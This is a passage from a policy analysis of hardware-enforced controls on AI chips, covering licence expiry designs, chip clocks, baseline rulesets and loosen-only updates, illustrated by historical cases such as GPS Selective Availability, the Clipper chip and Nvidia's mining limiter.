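A chip maker's incentives also depend on whether its competitors face the same rule. A rule that bound only American companies would let Huawei advertise its chips as free of American control. If every serious rival had to include the same mechanism, no vendor would lose customers to a chip without it. A large vendor might gain, because it can spread the fixed cost over more chips. A $100 million compliance programme would add $20 per chip for a vendor selling five million chips, but $2,000 per chip for one selling 50,000. This cost advantage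 gives some support to the fear, reported by Ansari, that established AI firms could use chip controls to keep out competitors.

A vendor would therefore be most likely to lobby for keeping a control that lets it sell where it otherwise couldn't, binds its rivals equally and lets it hold the keys. Reporting software could meet all three conditions. A flexHEG run by several governments would also let the vendor sell where it otherwise couldn't and might bind its rivals equally, but it would give the vendor less power over its own product than it has now.

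Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae. His party will then control both chambers of Congress. Nvidia will probably fight the bill, since a chip that stops without a licence is very close to the kill switch it condemned in 2025. It would have much less reason to push for an end to tracking. In the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". As long as senators of both parties share that concern, Nvidia risks more by asking to drop a free monitoring tool than by leaving it in place.

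## Installed technical controls that were removed or abandoned

Governments and companies have sometimes given up technical controls they had already built. The table outlines five cases. Three of the controls were in computer chips, one was in navigation satellites and one was a database.

| Control | Who installed it | Scale | Who wanted it gone | How it ended | What became of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
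| GPS Selective Availability, which made civilian positions less accurate | US Defense Department, 1990 | 24 satellites and over 4 million users in 2000 | Civilian users, transport officials and eventually the Defense Department | President Clinton ended its use in May 2000; a 2007 decision left it out of the next generation | Switched off, but probably still in older satellites |
| Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but let the government keep spare keys | US government and AT&T, 1993 | About 9,000 planned telephone devices | Privacy groups and cryptographers | Hardly anyone bought it, and the government had moved on by 1996 | Left in the devices |
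| Intel's processor serial number | Intel, 1999 | Every Pentium III, probably tens of millions | Privacy groups and some members of Congress | Intel left it out of its next processor design, announced in 2000 | Off by default, but still in the chips already sold |
| Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining | Nvidia, 2021 | Probably millions of graphics cards | Miners | Nvidia dropped it in a driver update in October 2022 | Switched off by software |
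| Britain's National Identity Register | Home Office, under a 2006 law | 15,000 people's details, on about 500 disks and 100 tapes | Both parties in the 2010 coalition government | Parliament ordered its destruction | Erased in 2011 |

### GPS Selective Availability

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its location. Selective Availability added deliberate errors to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use its full accuracy. The errors made a civilian receiver's calculated position wander by up to about 100 metres, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). Military receivers could remove the errors.

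The Defense Department introduced the errors on 25 March 1990 and could adjust their size. *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, an American government briefing note, records that the department first set them to zero that September for the Gulf War, in which many American troops carried civilian receivers. The department restored them ten months later, on 1 July 1991.

The Coast Guard was already helping civilians correct the errors before the government ended them, so the control no longer worked for anyone within range of a station. Each station compared its known position with the GPS reading and broadcast corrections, which gave nearby ships an accuracy of one to three metres. According to the government's web page *Selective Availability*, ending the errors made little difference to the accuracy of this service.

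In 1996 the White House said it intended to end Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals, within a decade, after giving the armed forces time and money to prepare. It also required yearly reviews from 2000. In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, asked military planners to work out how to end the errors. He later told reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that the department would not give them up until it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without disturbing users elsewhere. A final test of that ability succeeded early in 2000, and on 17 February the planners recommended switching the errors off. Clinton approved this on 28 April, and the errors stopped just after midnight on the night of 1 May.

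Money described the change as "essentially a software fix". Receivers needed no modification. According to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), accuracy would improve tenfold for the system's more than 4 million users. None of the officials at the briefing knew of any opposition.

Officials were less open about one motive. Two of Clinton's advisers said in a secret memo, since released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), that they hoped the decision would discourage Europe from building Galileo, a rival system that Europe went on to build. At the briefing, a Commerce Department official told reporters that other countries' systems were "not really a driver".

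Clinton's order also told the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent it from reactivating Selective Availability. His advisers thought the feature would be expensive to remove and might be useful against an unexpected threat. So the government stopped using the control in 2000, but the president kept the authority and the capability to bring it back.

No president has turned Selective Availability back on, despite two obvious occasions to do so. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government repeated that it had no intention of ever using the feature again. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, it said it could protect its forces without disrupting civilian GPS outside the war zone.

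On 18 September 2007, President George W. Bush approved a proposal to stop buying GPS satellites with Selective Availability. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged in *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) that this would not make GPS noticeably better, but said it would remove a source of uncertainty that had worried civilian users. The new generation of satellites, GPS III, was then due to start launching in 2013, according to Inside GNSS, but the first one launched in 2018, according to Mobility Engineering's *Space Systems Command Looks Ahead to New Era of GPS Success*.

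*GPS Operations / Modernization Update*, a Space Force official's presentation to civilian users, shows that nine of the 32 satellites in service as of 13 April 2026 were GPS III (Mediate, 2026). The other 23, or 72 per cent, came from earlier generations and can presumably still degrade the signal, nearly 26 years after the switch-off.

### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in 1993 and made its use voluntary. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the American government decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and federal agencies would store a copy and release it to investigators who had a court order, as *A Milestone in Encryption Control* explains.

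The government promised to buy telephone security devices from AT&T to create a market. A 1993 government document published by EPIC, a privacy group, put the cost of 9,000 devices at about $9 million and suggested paying for them mainly with assets seized from criminals.

Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had announced it could break. They also asked why companies should buy expensive hardware when ordinary software could increasingly do the same job. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw. Before an encrypted call, each device sent a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key. The receiving chip tested the block with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. A caller's equipment could therefore try random blocks until one passed, then make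 an encrypted call that the stored keys would not unlock.

According to Crypto Museum, AT&T's device was the only telephone encryptor that used the Clipper chip, and free encryption programs such as PGP led to the chip's early end. The government was the only major customer. In *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze writes that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

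By 1996 the administration had given up the Clipper chip but was promoting other ways to get access to encryption keys. That year PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, warned that the wrong technology could let a bad government watch everyone who opposed it and become "the last government we ever elect". Clipper was never used widely enough to test his warning.

### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processor would carry a unique number that software could read. Intel told computer makers that businesses could use the number to track their machines and that it could make online shopping more secure, according to The Register (2000).

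Privacy groups called for a boycott and parodied Intel's logo with the words "Big Brother Inside". In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the processor serial number to a Social Security number that would follow people around the internet. Intel then turned the number off by default and gave owners a program to control it. The off setting lasted only until the computer restarted, so the program had to run again each time.

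In May 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor design would not have the serial number. Its spokesman denied that privacy was the reason, although an anonymous Intel source had told the press that the planned security features were not worth the damage to the company's reputation. The Register also blamed a lack of interest from software firms. If hardly any programs used the number, Intel had little to lose by dropping it.

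When Intel left the unique readable number out of a new generation of processors, the chips it had already sold kept theirs. In the 2010s, Intel added a similar number to its server processors. It was locked unless the computer's maker or administrator enabled it.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded with Lite Hash Rate, a limiter that roughly halved a card's mining speed when it detected the mining of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards.

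Hackers and Nvidia spent the next year trying to outdo each other, until a full bypass appeared in May 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Nvidia still kept the limiter in its drivers, the software that lets a computer operate the card. On 15 September, Ethereum switched to a system that did not need mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported that other currencies were not profitable enough to replace it.

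The following month Nvidia released drivers for Windows and Linux that no longer activated the limiter, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. One owner found that his card mined twice as fast as before, and PC Gamer confirmed the change in its tests. Nvidia did not mention the change in the release notes. In *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), TechPowerUp suspected that the company wanted to clear unsold stock, while Digital Trends thought it might no longer have needed the limiter.

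A later driver could have turned the limiter back on. Owners could have chosen not to install that driver, but they would also have missed its bug fixes and improvements.

### Britain's National Identity Register

Britain's National Identity Register was the central database for the identity card scheme that Parliament approved in 2006. The Home Office built it to hold the fingerprints and personal details of millions of people. Only 15,000 people, about 0.02 per cent of the population, had joined when a Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition took office in 2010 and pledged to scrap it.

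The coalition's Identity Documents Act required the government to cancel all the cards within one month of becoming law and physically destroy the register within two, according to the Home Office. On 10 February 2011 the immigration minister, Damian Green, fed some of the last hard drives into an industrial shredder in Essex, watched by the journalist Mathieson (2011, *Minister destroys national identity register*). Contractors also wiped the disks and tapes magnetically, and the Home Office's *ID card database destroyed* said that the fragments would be incinerated. In March, Green told Parliament that he had deposited the contractors' certificates of destruction in its library (2011, *Cancellation of the ID card scheme*).

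Green said that he opposed the scheme on principle, not only to save money, according to SecureIDNews' *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011). He still supported biometric residence permits for foreigners, so the government continued to collect some fingerprints. Another government proposed a digital identity scheme in 2025, but it had no old register to revive.

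### Controls abandoned early and controls removed at scale

Clipper and the National Identity Register ended before they were widely used. Cancelling a control is relatively easy when few people have it and few officials have built their work around it, so these cases are weak evidence about whether governments would give up a control installed in most large data centres. They suggest that opponents have a better chance of ending a control early on.

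GPS, Intel's serial number and Nvidia's limiter are more relevant because each was in wide use. In all three cases, nobody removed the control from equipment already in service. The Defense Department and Nvidia switched theirs off with software, and Intel let owners keep the number off. Of the five capabilities, only the register was erased, and it consisted of about 600 disks and tapes held by one government.

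### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | GPS | Clipper | Intel | Nvidia | Identity register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control had stopped working | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Removal helped its owner | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Probably | Yes, politically |
| Buyers or users had alternatives | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No agency depended on it | Yes, once the military had a substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
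| An off-switch already existed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Technical failure does not seem to be enough to end a control. Nvidia kept its limiter for about five months after hackers had fully defeated it, and dropped it only after Ethereum mining had ended. A control can also end without failing, since the identity register was working when Green shredded it.

In most of these cases, removing the control helped its owner. Intel protected its reputation, and the American government made GPS more attractive to the world while giving up almost nothing. A government that ran a chip control would gain less directly from ending it, because most of the benefit would go to data centres and chip makers. It might still be persuaded if the control was driving foreign customers to a rival's chips.

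Comparing Clipper with CALEA, the wiretapping law of 1994, shows how alternatives affect whether a control lasts. Both came from the same administration and were meant to preserve the government's ability to listen to calls. But customers could refuse to buy a Clipper device and use free software instead, whereas CALEA bound every telephone company. Clipper soon disappeared, while the wiretap systems were still in place 30 years later, when the Salt Typhoon hackers exploited them. Similarly, buyers could abandon an optional chip control much more easily than one that every major manufacturer had to include.

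Of the five causes, only the absence of an agency that depended on the control was present in every case. In the GPS case, the military first had to end its own dependence by developing a way to block the signal in one region. Wartime identity cards also fit, because the agencies that used them had substitutes for many purposes. The most important factor may therefore be whether the agencies that rely on a control have an acceptable substitute.

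All three controls in wide use had an off-switch. Without one, the Defense Department would have had to wait for new satellites, and Nvidia would have had to recall its cards or leave the limiter running. But the same switch can usually turn a control back on, as happened with GPS in 1991.

### What the five cases can prove

All five controls ended, so they cannot be used to estimate how often controls end, just as the best-known surveillance laws cannot be used to estimate how often legislatures renew temporary powers.

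The comparison of causes is also weak. Even if each of the five causes is treated as simply present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Several explanations therefore fit equally well. A proper test would also have to include controls that survived.

Two of the three widely used controls also belonged to companies, which lose sales if customers dislike a product. GPS is therefore the only one of the five cases in which a government gave up a security control already in wide use. One case is enough to disprove the claim that governments never do this, but not enough to show that they are likely to.

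### GPS as a precedent for chips

The American government ended Selective Availability in stages, each of which has a rough equivalent for a chip control:

1. In 1996 it announced a latest date for ending the errors and required yearly reviews. The partners in a chip treaty could do the same.
2. By early 2000 it had tested a substitute. For chips, this might be another way to check on rivals' AI development.
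3. In May 2000 it set the errors to zero. The approvers of a flexHEG could sign an update that lifted every restriction.
4. In 2007 it decided to leave the feature out of the next generation. Governments could stop requiring guarantee processors in new chips.
5. Since 2018 it has been launching satellites without the feature. Data centres would gradually replace their older chips.

A chip control could repeat the long gap between the third stage and the fifth. For 18 years after the switch-off, every satellite the government launched came from a generation designed before the 2007 decision. If the approvers of a chip control followed the same timetable, manufacturers could go on installing dormant guarantee processors long after the restrictions had ended. The approvers could shorten the gap by deciding at the same time to switch off the control and to leave it out of new designs.

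GPS also suggests that switching off a control may become harder to reverse over time. GPS had over 4 million users in 2000 and now has over 6 billion, many of whom rely on an accuracy that civilians did not have in the 1990s. Bringing back the errors would now disrupt far more of the world's economy. Companies that had built their businesses on unrestricted chips would likewise have a strong reason to oppose new restrictions.

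But the American government owns the whole GPS system, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020) states, so Clinton's order was enough to change all the satellites within hours. He needed no other country's consent, and users did not have to install anything. A flexHEG's final update would need the signatures of several governments, and then the chips' owners would have to install it.

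The same difference could make a chip control harder to revive. A president could have restored the GPS errors as easily as Clinton removed them, and civilian users could not have refused. Reviving a flexHEG control would again require its approvers' signatures and, in many cases, the owners' cooperation.

GPS users would also have quickly noticed if the errors had returned, because anyone with a receiver at a known location could measure them. A chip owner would notice if a job stopped running but might not be able to tell whether a supposedly retired guarantee processor was still keeping logs.

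The substitute may be the hardest part of the GPS example to repeat with chips. The American military stopped adding errors to GPS signals worldwide because it could still deny GPS to an enemy where it was fighting, which preserved most of the power it cared about. Intelligence agencies that relied on chip controls to watch a rival's AI development would probably want an equally good substitute before giving up the controls, and nobody has yet shown that another method of checking would satisfy them.

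## Expiry dates enforced by the chip, and the clocks they need

The American government ended the GPS errors through a series of decisions over more than a decade, and it could have stopped after any of them. A chip control might depend less on later decisions if the chip had its own expiry date. The guarantee processor would count down to that date, then stop enforcing its rules unless governments renewed them.

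The flexHEG reports and several related proposals put expiry dates on the owner's permission to use the chip. This is a locking expiry, meaning that when the date passes, the chip stops or works under restrictions until someone renews the permission. Under a releasing expiry, the restrictions would end instead. The choice affects who has a reason to renew the control and what kind of clock the chip needs.

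### Operating licences and update lifetimes

An operating licence, the signed permission a chip needs to keep working, expires after a set time or a set amount of work. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each licence also states the oldest firmware version the chip may run. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if it has run too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the latest licence allows.

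The version number makes updates compulsory. Suppose a chip is running version 7 when the approvers publish version 8, which sets a tighter limit on training. The owner can keep using version 7 until the current licence runs out. But the next licence requires version 8, so the owner must install it or stop work.

If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would make new rules take effect sooner but give operators more work. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, so that licences could enter a secure data centre without letting secrets out.

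Aarne and Petrie put the time limit on the firmware update instead, and a clock on the device tracks it. Their example limit is three months, but they would start with about one month so that the approvers could quickly correct mistakes in the first versions. Each update sets its own limit, so the approvers could lengthen it as the firmware became more reliable, or shorten it if AI began to develop faster.

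In the basic configuration, every approver must sign a new update, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the current one. If extensions also needed every signature, one government that disliked a proposed update could let every chip lock, and might use that threat to win concessions. A majority rule doesn't fully solve this, because if there are only three approvers, two of them can refuse an extension together and make demands of the third.

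Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single approver extend an update. One approver could then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres after all the approvers had agreed on stricter ones. Its chips could not detect that a newer update existed. One remedy is to have chips report their firmware version by remote attestation. Another is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that no approver could sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the second remedy to further research.

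### Allowances that fall with use

A licence can also run out through use. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence that lets an existing chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use these up in about six days. Each licence works on only one chip and cannot be reused.

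Other quantities would also work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists energy, arithmetic operations and the amount of data sent to memory, and suggests that a chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the owner of an offline chip could load its licences from a physical drive.

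The most thorough use of a falling allowance is in a design that has no central guarantee processor. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100. Each block works as follows:

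1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a set amount.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block controls.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

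Suppose a block receives a licence for a million operations and performs 400,000. If the chip then loses power, the block loses the remaining 600,000 and needs a new licence. Ansari considers the large number of blocks a strength, since an attacker has to defeat many of them, but notes that each one is exposed on the chip's surface. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure.

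This design would make owners extremely dependent on the authority. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that a broken network connection would not stop the chips immediately.

If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, chips with embedded off-switches would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries or regions. Destroying the keys might be a way to end control through a flexHEG, if a final update had already removed the need for licences, but it would make chips with embedded off-switches unusable. Issuing one last, very large licence would not keep those chips working permanently either, because their allowance returns to zero at every restart.

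The authority could instead publish its private key, which would let owners sign their own licences. No later government could make the key secret again. In this design the key signs only licences, so publishing it would not let anyone impose new rules. A flexHEG approver could not safely do the same, because it also uses its key to approve firmware, and criminals could use the published key to install their own firmware.

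### The reverse of a sunset clause

A sunset clause ends the government's power if the legislature fails to act, whereas a locking expiry ends the owner's use of the chip if the authority fails to act. Section 215 expired in 2020 because the House and the Senate could not agree on the terms of renewal. The same disagreement over a chip licence would have left the restrictions in place and shut down the data centres.

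Suppose five governments, A to E, are the approvers of a flexHEG. As in Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, new rules need all five signatures. Extending the current rules needs three. The rules expire on 31 March, and A and B want to extend them. C, D and E think the danger has passed and refuse to sign, so the extension fails.

Under a locking expiry, every chip stops on 1 April, including those in C, D and E. These three governments cannot lift the rules themselves, because that would require a new update, which A and B will not sign. By refusing, C, D and E have shut down their own data centres without getting the rules lifted.

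They could foresee this in March, so at least one of them would probably sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control costs C $2 billion a quarter in lost business and a stoppage would cost it $20 billion. If D and E have already refused, only C's signature can prevent the stoppage, so C would lose less by signing. It would face the same choice in June, and would keep renewing any control that cost it less than $20 billion a quarter.

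Under a releasing expiry, the same three refusals end the control on 1 April. C saves $2 billion a quarter by refusing. A and B cannot bring the rules back alone, because new rules need all five signatures.

The choice of expiry also changes the effect of the signature threshold. When rules have no end date, withholding signatures keeps the existing restrictions in force. With a releasing expiry, withholding signatures ends the restrictions, so a higher threshold makes the control easier to end. If all five governments had to sign an extension, any one of them could end the control by refusing, whereas all five would have to refuse if one signature were enough.

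A locking expiry can still give opponents some bargaining power, because A and B would lose their chips too. C, D and E might have little to lose from a stoppage if A owned nine-tenths of the chips, and A might agree to lift the restrictions to keep its data centres running. But this power depends on how badly each government needs its chips, so the governments with the most at stake in AI would find it hardest to refuse.

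There is a serious argument for locking. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some people might welcome a veto over the whole industry, since AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major party. They think this would be most feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. Chips running existing systems could keep working under fixed rules that barred them from research and development. When governments disagree, someone who expects unrestricted development to end in catastrophe would rather have chips sit idle than run without restrictions, while someone more worried about a permanent control would choose the opposite default. They disagree mainly about which mistake would do more harm, which the choice of expiry cannot settle.

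### Why a releasing expiry is hard to renew

Designers also have a technical reason to prefer locking. The owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and could block a shutdown signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that a licence with a time limit is the only reliable remote off-switch, because it stops the chip when no message arrives. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, uses the same default. A signed licence gives the device a computing budget and a time window, and the device halts when either runs out.

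The same reasoning counts against a simple releasing expiry. To renew the control, the approvers would have to send the chip a message telling it to stay restricted, and an owner who wanted the restrictions to end could choose not to install it. The control could then end even if all five governments had voted to extend it.

They could avoid this by using both kinds of expiry in one chip. Suppose the chip needs a new licence every three months until 31 December 2035 and works without one after that. If the approvers decide to keep the control, they put a later end date into a firmware update, and every new licence then requires that update. An owner who refuses the update can't use the chip after the current licence expires.

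However, the approvers would have to decide early. An owner who received a three-month licence on 1 November could ignore the update until the control ended. To prevent this, the approvers would have to publish the extension by the end of September, so that all earlier licences ran out before the end date. Opponents would therefore know in advance when to hold out, much as with a sunset clause.

The closest thing in the flexHEG reports to an expiry date that lifts restrictions is the binding commitment. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could commit their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, with no way to withdraw early. Two rival AI developers might each do this on condition that the other did. The restrictions are evidently meant to lapse when the time is up, because the reports advise participants to renew early so that others have some warning if one of them plans to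 leave.

Here the owner decides whether to renew, so nobody needs to force a message onto the chip. But the arrangement depends on each participant continuing to want it, so it would suit an agreement between a few developers better than rules a government imposes on unwilling owners.

### What each kind of expiry needs from a clock

Under a locking expiry, an owner gains if the chip's clock runs slow. At half speed, a 90-day licence would last 180 days. Under a releasing expiry, the owner gains if the clock runs fast, because a ten-year control would end after five years at double speed. Ordinary inaccuracy hardly matters, since a typical quartz clock drifts by only about ten minutes a year, but designers would have to protect the clock against deliberate interference. A chip with both kinds of expiry would need protection against both slowing the clock and speeding it up.

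With a releasing expiry, the owner also needs protection from the approvers, who could prolong the control by setting the clock back. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a system for small processors in connected devices, in which a counter measures the time since the last restart. Any firmware with the highest level of privilege can set this counter to any value, so the designers let only one small trusted program run at that level. In a flexHEG, the approvers decide which firmware runs, so a releasing expiry would need a clock that no firmware update could set back.

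The chip could get the time from a battery-backed clock, a cycle counter or a server that signs the time.

| Source of time | After a power cut | Without a network | While the chip is in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock | Keeps running until the battery fails | Works normally | Keeps running until the battery fails |
| Cycle counter | Loses its count unless secure memory has saved it | Works normally | Stands still |
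| Signed network time | The chip must ask for the time again | Someone must carry the messages in and out | No effect; the chip asks again when it restarts |

A battery-backed clock would track the date most closely. Tamper-responsive enclosures will probably need a battery anyway, so the clock might be able to share it. But AI chips may run for many years, and designers would have to decide what a chip should do if its battery fails and the clock loses the date. Under a locking expiry, the chip could stop until it received the time from a trusted source. Under a releasing expiry, a chip that stayed restricted could remain so past its expiry date because of a worn-out battery, but if battery failure lifted the restrictions, owners would have a reason to let the battery fail. Either way, the chip would need a second source of time.

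Engineers have already faced this problem in much smaller devices. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) describes devices that check whether a customer has a right to use a service. Some had no battery-backed clock, and a complete loss of power occasionally reset them to a factory date, which could make an expired permission valid again. The paper's remedy is for each device to save the time whenever it connects to the network. If the clock shows a time earlier than the saved one after a restart, the device must check with the network again.

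On a chip with a releasing expiry, the same kind of reset would prolong the control. A chip nine years into a ten-year term would start the term again. Saving the time would limit the loss to the period since the last save, but a chip switched off for two years would still need an outside time source to count those years.

A cycle counter needs no battery, because it counts only while the chip is working. Petrie chose cycles for the 2024 licence because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip spends in use. But an owner could leave chips idle to save licensed cycles for later, or stockpile unused licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to discourage saving cycles, and Petrie would have regulators ask for proof that earlier licences had been used before issuing more. In the 2024 design, a chip that loses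 power also loses the rest of its current licence. This limits saving but penalises an honest owner for a power cut.

Cycle counters are a poor way to time an expiry that lifts a restriction, because they advance only while the chip is running. A ten-year limit would be set at about 6.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> cycles, assuming the chip runs continuously at two billion cycles a second. A chip that spent four years in a warehouse would stay restricted for four years longer than one that ran all the time. Each chip would be released on its own schedule, so governments could not name a date on which the control would end.

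With signed network time, a chip sends a request containing a new random number, and a trusted server returns a signed date. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply. A late reply contains a past date, so a delay can make the chip's clock slow but never fast. Under a locking expiry, the chip would therefore have to reject replies that took too long. Under a releasing expiry, a delay could only make the owner wait longer for the release.

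However, if a releasing expiry relied on signed time, whoever runs the servers could keep the control going by not replying, because the chip would never receive proof that the end date had passed. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar risk with location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a computer at a known place. Whoever runs that computer could shut down a particular chip by ignoring it. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous and letting chips trust computers run by several states.

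Time servers could use the same safeguards. The chip could accept a date once most of the servers had confirmed it, so no single government could withhold the time or bring the end date forward. A releasing expiry might work best with a battery-backed clock that firmware could not set back, with these servers as a second source. A data centre with no network could receive the servers' replies on a drive, as it would its licences.

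### The baseline ruleset

A baseline ruleset would make an expiry that locks the chip less severe. When the current rules expired, the chip would fall back to a fixed minimum of permitted computing instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights, because no authority could take it away by refusing to renew a licence.

They suggest two ways to define the minimum. The chip could allow any work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, provided the chip could confirm that the cluster's outside connections were too slow for it to be part of a larger cluster. It could also allow particular jobs that authorities had signed as safe, such as running a specific AI model with specific safeguards. If the authorities approved most popular models, most chips that only ran models could work without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. But an approved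 model might turn out to be dangerous years later, when nobody could withdraw the approval.

The baseline would reduce the cost of refusing to renew a control. In the earlier example, a complete stoppage would cost country C $20 billion a quarter. If the baseline preserved 80 per cent of that value, refusal would cost C $4 billion, which is more than the $2 billion the control costs. At 95 per cent, refusal would cost $1 billion, and C would do better to refuse. A generous baseline therefore gives opponents some of the freedom they would have under a releasing expiry.

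Petrie and Aarne recognise that the baseline is hard to set. If it allows too much, governments cannot use the chips to enforce much, and if it allows too little, it is almost the same as having no baseline. They think a generous baseline could make separate extensions unnecessary, because an expiry would no longer be catastrophic. But they doubt that major states would accept being indefinitely unable to do advanced AI research.

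This also means that falling back to a baseline does not end the control. If the approvers stopped cooperating and the last rules expired, the guarantee processor would keep enforcing the baseline for as long as the chip worked, and the minimum use it guarantees would become the most the chip allowed. Large clusters would remain under restrictions that nobody had chosen to renew, and lifting those restrictions would take new signatures.

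The approvers could not repair the baseline without the owners' cooperation, as with any rule they have promised never to revoke. If the baseline contained a loophole that allowed dangerous work, the owners who used the loophole would have the least reason to install a repair. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early flexHEGs, though designers might add one later.

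### The loosen-only rule

Under a loosen-only rule, later updates could relax restrictions but never add them. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, although it works in the opposite direction from Higgs's ratchet effect. In principle, the approvers could end the control on such a chip permanently by issuing a final update that lifted every restriction.

The simplest way Aarne and Petrie propose to achieve this is to make updates voluntary. Owners could install only the updates that benefited them, and refuse any that required their chips to report to an outside authority. This would protect owners from foreign approvers, but a government could still order data centres in its own country to install stricter rules.

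A stronger version would have the chip reject any update that added restrictions. The chip can easily check this when the rule is a single number. If the current limit on a training run is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the chip can accept an update that raises it to 10<sup>26</sup> and reject one that lowers it to 10<sup>24</sup>. But an update might raise the limit and also require a monthly report, which would make the rules looser in one way and stricter in another. The chip would need a precise definition of "looser" that covered every possible rule, and Aarne and Petrie warn that rules about future rules are hard to write.

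The same method could make an end date more credible. Under a loosen-only rule, the approvers could end a control early but not extend it, so a promise to end it in 2035 would not depend on their restraint in 2034. They would also be unable to keep the control if the danger turned out to be greater than they had expected.

A loosen-only control would have to start strict, since its approvers could never tighten it. Aarne and Petrie imagine that governments might accept one after a major AI accident. The first rules could ban all computing above a moderate limit, and later updates could add exceptions for work that proved safe. The restricted chips might go first to data centres that run only approved models, while most of the world's existing chips stayed unrestricted. But better algorithms might eventually make work below the limit dangerous too, and the approvers could not lower the limit.

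The rule might also make approvers slower to relax anything. A government that can't reverse a mistake may wait until it is certain instead of trying looser rules for a year. A loosen-only control could therefore stay strict for longer than an ordinary one, even though it would be harder to revive once it ended.

Loosen-only rules have the same problem with repairs as the baseline. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that if the original firmware failed to block something it should have blocked, nobody could force owners to install a fix. This is a strong objection while the control is in force, because the flaw benefits the owner and harms everyone relying on the rules.

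The objection becomes weaker once the approvers have lifted every restriction. A flaw then no longer helps the owner avoid a rule, but it might let an intruder steal data or stop the chip, so most owners would want it repaired. Someone would still have to write and sign the repair, and a chip that rejected new restrictions would have to check that the repair contained none. If that check were part of the updatable firmware, the approvers could remove it first and then add restrictions. The loosen-only rule would therefore have to be in a part of the chip that no update could change, so nobody could correct a mistake in it.

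## One-time fuses as a permanent off-switch for the control

Like a loosen-only rule, a permanent end to a control would have to be built into a part of the chip that updates cannot reach. Most advanced processors already have many such parts, called eFuses, which are tiny elements that a chip can change electrically once and cannot change back. Designers could wire an eFuse so that blowing it disconnected the guarantee processor from the accelerator and let the accelerator run freely.

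No one appears to have published a design for a fuse that retires an AI chip control. The flexHEG reports propose fuses, but only to disable the accelerator if someone tampers with it. Engineers could probably build a retirement fuse from parts they already use, but deciding who may blow it, and when, is harder.

### How eFuses and antifuses work

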